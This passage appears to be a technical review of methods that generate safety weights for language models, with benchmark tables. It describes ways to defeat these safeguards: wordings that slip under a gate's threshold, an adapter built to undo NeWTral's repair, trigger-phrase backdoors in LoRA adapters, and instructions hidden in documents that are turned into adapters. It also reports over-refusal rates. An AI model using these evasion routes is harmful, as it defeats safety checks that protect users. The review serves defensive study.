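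### Does each model need its own side network?

Several of the paper's experiments suggest that the side network doesn't have to fit its model closely. On four held-out LLaMA models, HyperSafe averaged 61.6% accuracy with 0.1% harmful answers. Without calibration prompts from each model's own field, it averaged 60.1% and 0.3%. A side network generated for a model fine-tuned with LoRA also worked, unchanged, on a model whose weights had all been fine-tuned on the same data. Aliev and colleagues don't report the obvious control, one side network trained on all 18 training models and used for every new one, so the benefit of generating a separate network for each model is unclear.

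The diversity of the training data mattered more. Leaving out the instruction-following datasets raised the harmful rate from 0.05% to 4.88%, while leaving out other kinds of data barely changed it. Removing the training signal for safe prompts reduced accuracy to 48.9% because the side network blocked ordinary questions.

The paper's comparison of HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier with 12 billion weights, is less informative than it looks because the two failure rates measure different things. On BeaverTails, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.1% for HyperSafe, which counts harmful answers, and 53.6% for Llama Guard. The fine-tuned LLaMA models answered at most 41.7% of those prompts harmfully with no filter, and adding a filter can't raise that number. The 53.6% must therefore count prompts that Llama Guard failed to flag, including many that the model would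 have answered harmlessly.

All three test sets consist of direct harmful requests. The paper doesn't test disguised prompts or discuss limitations. An attacker who can only write prompts can't change the side network's weights, because the hypernetwork has already run, but can look for a wording that scores below 0.5 and still gets a harmful answer. An attacker who has the weights could search for such a wording using gradients through the main model and the side network together.

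### An adapter for each list of policies

Compliance2LoRA generates a LoRA adapter from written safety policies. The eight policies cover harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy and intellectual property. A frozen text encoder turns each policy into a vector, and attention layers combine the vectors into one. To switch a policy off, the operator masks its vector so that the attention layers ignore it. A generator then turns the combined vector into a single adapter that every layer of the main model shares, which keeps the generator's output small.

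Pathmanathan and Huang generated the training data with the main model. For each harmful request, they collected four answers by putting different policies in the prompt: all eight, all except the relevant one, only the relevant one, and none. They then removed the policies from the prompt and trained the generator to make the model reproduce each answer when the same policies were switched on.

In a second stage, the generator learned which of two answers to prefer depending on the mask. If someone asks for a stranger's home address, the training favours the answer written with all eight policies when the privacy policy is on, and the answer written without that policy when it is off.

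The table shows the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 judged safe with all the policies on. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about the policies from memory, so each set of policies needs its own model.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.708 | 0.800 |
| Policies in the prompt | 0.875 | 0.936 |
| Deliberative alignment | 0.845 | 0.970 |
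| Compliance2LoRA | 0.901 | 0.976 |

On the 7B model, the generated adapter performs about as well as deliberative alignment. The baselines may also be weaker than they should be. According to the appendix, the second stage of deliberative alignment trains the model to prefer one of two identical answers, which would teach it nothing unless this is a misprint. The two scores for putting the policies in the prompt also appear in another table as results for a different experiment, so one of the tables may contain a copying error. It is clearer that the adapter reduces the amount of text the model has to process. The 7B model processed an average of 577 tokens per request with the adapter, compared with 2,082 with the policies in the prompt.

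### Combinations that training left out

No training example had exactly two policies switched off. To test such combinations, Pathmanathan and Huang chose pairs from three policies and used a GPT model to count how often the main model explicitly discussed each policy in its reasoning. These are the counts for the 7B model.

| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
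| None | 266 | 172 | 97 |
| Misinformation and privacy | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 75 | 183 | 62 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 359 | 79 | 66 |

When the operator switched a policy off, the model discussed it 32% to 77% less, so the masks partly work in new pairs. But the model still discussed the masked policies fairly often, and switching off privacy and sexual content made it discuss misinformation 35% more.

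The model's behavior is also only loosely related to what it discusses. Masking a policy generally lowered the share of safe answers in that policy's category, but the drop was smaller for violence because the base model already refused many violent requests.

The new combinations all use the same eight policies. A generator could handle them by learning to turn each policy on or off, without learning to interpret its wording, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on a new policy written by an operator. The paper also doesn't test an attack designed against the generated adapter.

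HyperSafe generates weights from a model's activations and Compliance2LoRA generates them from a list of policies, so neither method's weights change from one prompt to the next.

### Repairing somebody else's adapter

A generator can also take weights as its input. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) address the problem that people download specialist adapters, such as those for medicine or law, that never learned to refuse anything. Their method, NeWTral, is a weight transfer function like those for image classifiers. They trained pairs of adapters on the same specialist data, one with added safety examples and one without, and taught a network to turn the unsafe adapter in each pair into the safe one.

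NeWTral blends two such networks, one that makes small corrections and one that makes large ones. A router sets the proportions for each matrix from simple statistics of the weights. Across seven main models, this cut the average rate of harmful answers from about 70% to 13%, while answers to ordinary questions stayed close to the original adapter's. Mixing safety examples into the original training cut the rate further, to 2%, but the person downloading the adapter usually doesn't have the data for that.

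This is one of the few cases where the update clearly has to depend on the conditioning signal. The weight changes that made different specialist adapters safe were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. NeWTral removed 85% of the harmful answers, while three rival methods that apply a fixed kind of correction removed 14% to 25%.

Yet the network that makes large corrections produced adapters with a similarity of 0.909 to one another, and it was the safest version on some models. It did this by discarding much of the adapters' specialized expertise. A nearly uniform update can evidently make a model refuse, but the adapter-specific part preserves the expertise.

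Arazzi and colleagues ran harder tests of their method than those in the other two papers. Repairing adapters lowered the success rates of two automated attacks, which disguise or rewrite requests, from 72% and 89% to 28% and 33%. On 14 adapters downloaded from a public site, the repair cut harmful answers only from 49.2% to 34.9%.

They also tested an attack outside their threat model, in which a publisher has a copy of NeWTral and designs an adapter to defeat it. The publisher optimises the adapter through the frozen translator until the "repaired" version is close to the unsafe original. The resulting model answered 85.0% of harmful questions. Without the attack, the rate was 2.5% after repair and 82.5% before it. Someone who supplies the generator's input and knows how the generator works can therefore largely undo its protection, much as adaptive attacks undid the defences for images.

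### Changing the weights for each prompt

The published method that comes closest to predicting safety weights for each prompt appears to be *CLEAR* (2026). It trains one LoRA adapter on harmful requests paired with safe responses, then uses a small network, the gate, to decide how much of it each prompt receives:

W(x) = W + g(x)·ΔW

Here ΔW is the fixed adapter and g(x) is a number between 0 and 1. The formula is nearly the same as the one for LoRD, the adapter defence for image generators. If a stored weight is 0.8 and the adapter would change it by −0.5, the weight becomes 0.35 for a prompt with g = 0.9 and 0.75 for a prompt with g = 0.1. The gate that computes g(x) has only 664,129 weights and reads the main model's activations on the prompt before the answer begins. It was trained on about 260,000 labelled prompts, including disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look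 suspicious.

The table compares CLEAR with the same kind of adapter left on for every prompt. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, GSM8K tests school mathematics and MMLU tests general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Main model | Safety adapter | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Safe prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 32.3 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
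| Llama-3-8B | Always on | 0.0 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | CLEAR | 0.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 9.5 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Always on | 1.0 | 4.4 | 38.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLEAR | 0.0 | 9.6 | 41.6 | 55.4 |

The static adapter stops harmful answers as well as CLEAR does. The gate helps on ordinary questions, where it recovers most of the mathematics performance that Llama lost with the static adapter and some of what Gemma lost. This benefit made input-conditioned weights attractive, but it isn't consistent. CLEAR had the lowest MMLU score of the three Llama versions, and it doubled the share of safe prompts that Gemma refused.

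The HarmBench prompts here are plain requests. The paper's adaptive test is more ambitious but hard to interpret. It uses gradients to choose small changes to Gemma's activations, meant to make the model begin a harmful answer. Depending on the layer, the attack succeeded on 0% to 18.4% of prompts with CLEAR and 31% to 54% with the static adapter.

But CLEAR had extra help in this test, because the gate also controlled a correction that pulls activations back towards those of harmless prompts. The attack's objective also had no term for lowering the gate's score, which is the natural target. If a user finds a wording that the gate scores near zero, the model answers with almost none of the safety adapter applied, and the unprotected Llama gave harmful answers to about a third of HarmBench prompts. *CLEAR* lists this among its limitations.

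Other recent methods respond to each prompt without generating a full weight update:

- *AlphaSteer* (2025) adds a vector Δh to the main model's activation h, where Δ is a learned matrix. The vector differs from prompt to prompt, but h + Δh equals (I + Δ)h, where I is the identity matrix, so the method amounts to a fixed weight change.
- *HyperSteer* (2025) has a hypernetwork that writes a vector for each pair of prompt and instruction, which is like generating new biases. It is a general tool for steering a model, for example towards answering in C++.
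- *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) stores several corrective adapters and uses a router to switch one on when an answer turns harmful.
- *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) detects attempts to get round the model's refusals, stores them with a refusal as the correct answer, and fine-tunes the model on the collection during use.

Fine-tuning a language model during use carries the risk described for test-time adaptation, because the people sending prompts supply the training data. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that updating a model's weights on each input can weaken its safeguards.

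### When a stranger's text becomes weights

HyperSafe and Compliance2LoRA work from inputs that an operator controls, but many newer generators do not. Wen and colleagues list generators that turn documents, code repositories and written agent skills into adapters, and any of these inputs might come from the internet. An instruction hidden in a web page is already dangerous when the page is in the prompt. If a generator turns the page into an adapter instead, the instruction could affect every answer while the adapter is loaded, and a filter that checks the prompt would not detect it.

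Research on adapters trained in the ordinary way gives some reason to worry. Lelle (2026) showed in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that an adapter can score normally on standard tests but have hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. Such behaviour is hard to see by inspecting the weights, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

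Detectors that read an adapter's weights can work well on one model and poorly on another. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 statistics of its weight update and separated clean adapters from tampered ones with 100% accuracy on three kinds of main model. Lelle's weight-based detector was also perfect on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but it did only somewhat better than chance on a related model with 7 billion. Detecting tampering by running the adapter on a set of test phrases carried over better between models.

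Repair is harder than detection. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare how the main model represents harmful requests with and without the adapter, then shift its activations back towards the trusted version. This cut the success rate of hidden triggers from 74–78% to 39–50%, depending on the main model, and lowered accuracy on the adapter's own task by one to two points.

No published study appears to have tested whether text given to a generator can plant hidden behaviour in the adapter it produces. Existing detectors might not catch such behaviour, because they were trained on fine-tuned adapters. Generated adapters can look very different from fine-tuned ones, as SHINE's did, so a detector that relies on weight statistics would need new training examples.

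It is also uncertain how easy the attack would be. A generator can only combine the patterns it learned in training, and it may never have learned one that activates only on a trigger. But generators like Doc-to-LoRA learn to make the model behave as though the document were in its prompt, which would presumably include following instructions in the document. The attack on NeWTral succeeded by choosing the generator's input, although that input was weights, which are easier to optimise than readable text. An attacker could also target the generator's training, since some generators, such as LatentSkill's, learn from documents collected from public sites.

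A direct test would be to plant an instruction in a document, generate an adapter from it and check whether the model follows the instruction on unrelated questions. The baseline would be to put the same document in the prompt. Until someone runs this test, operators can at least inspect the text an adapter is generated from. Wen and colleagues point out that a system can store and edit its adapters as text and generate the weights only when it needs them, and text is much easier to screen than a matrix.
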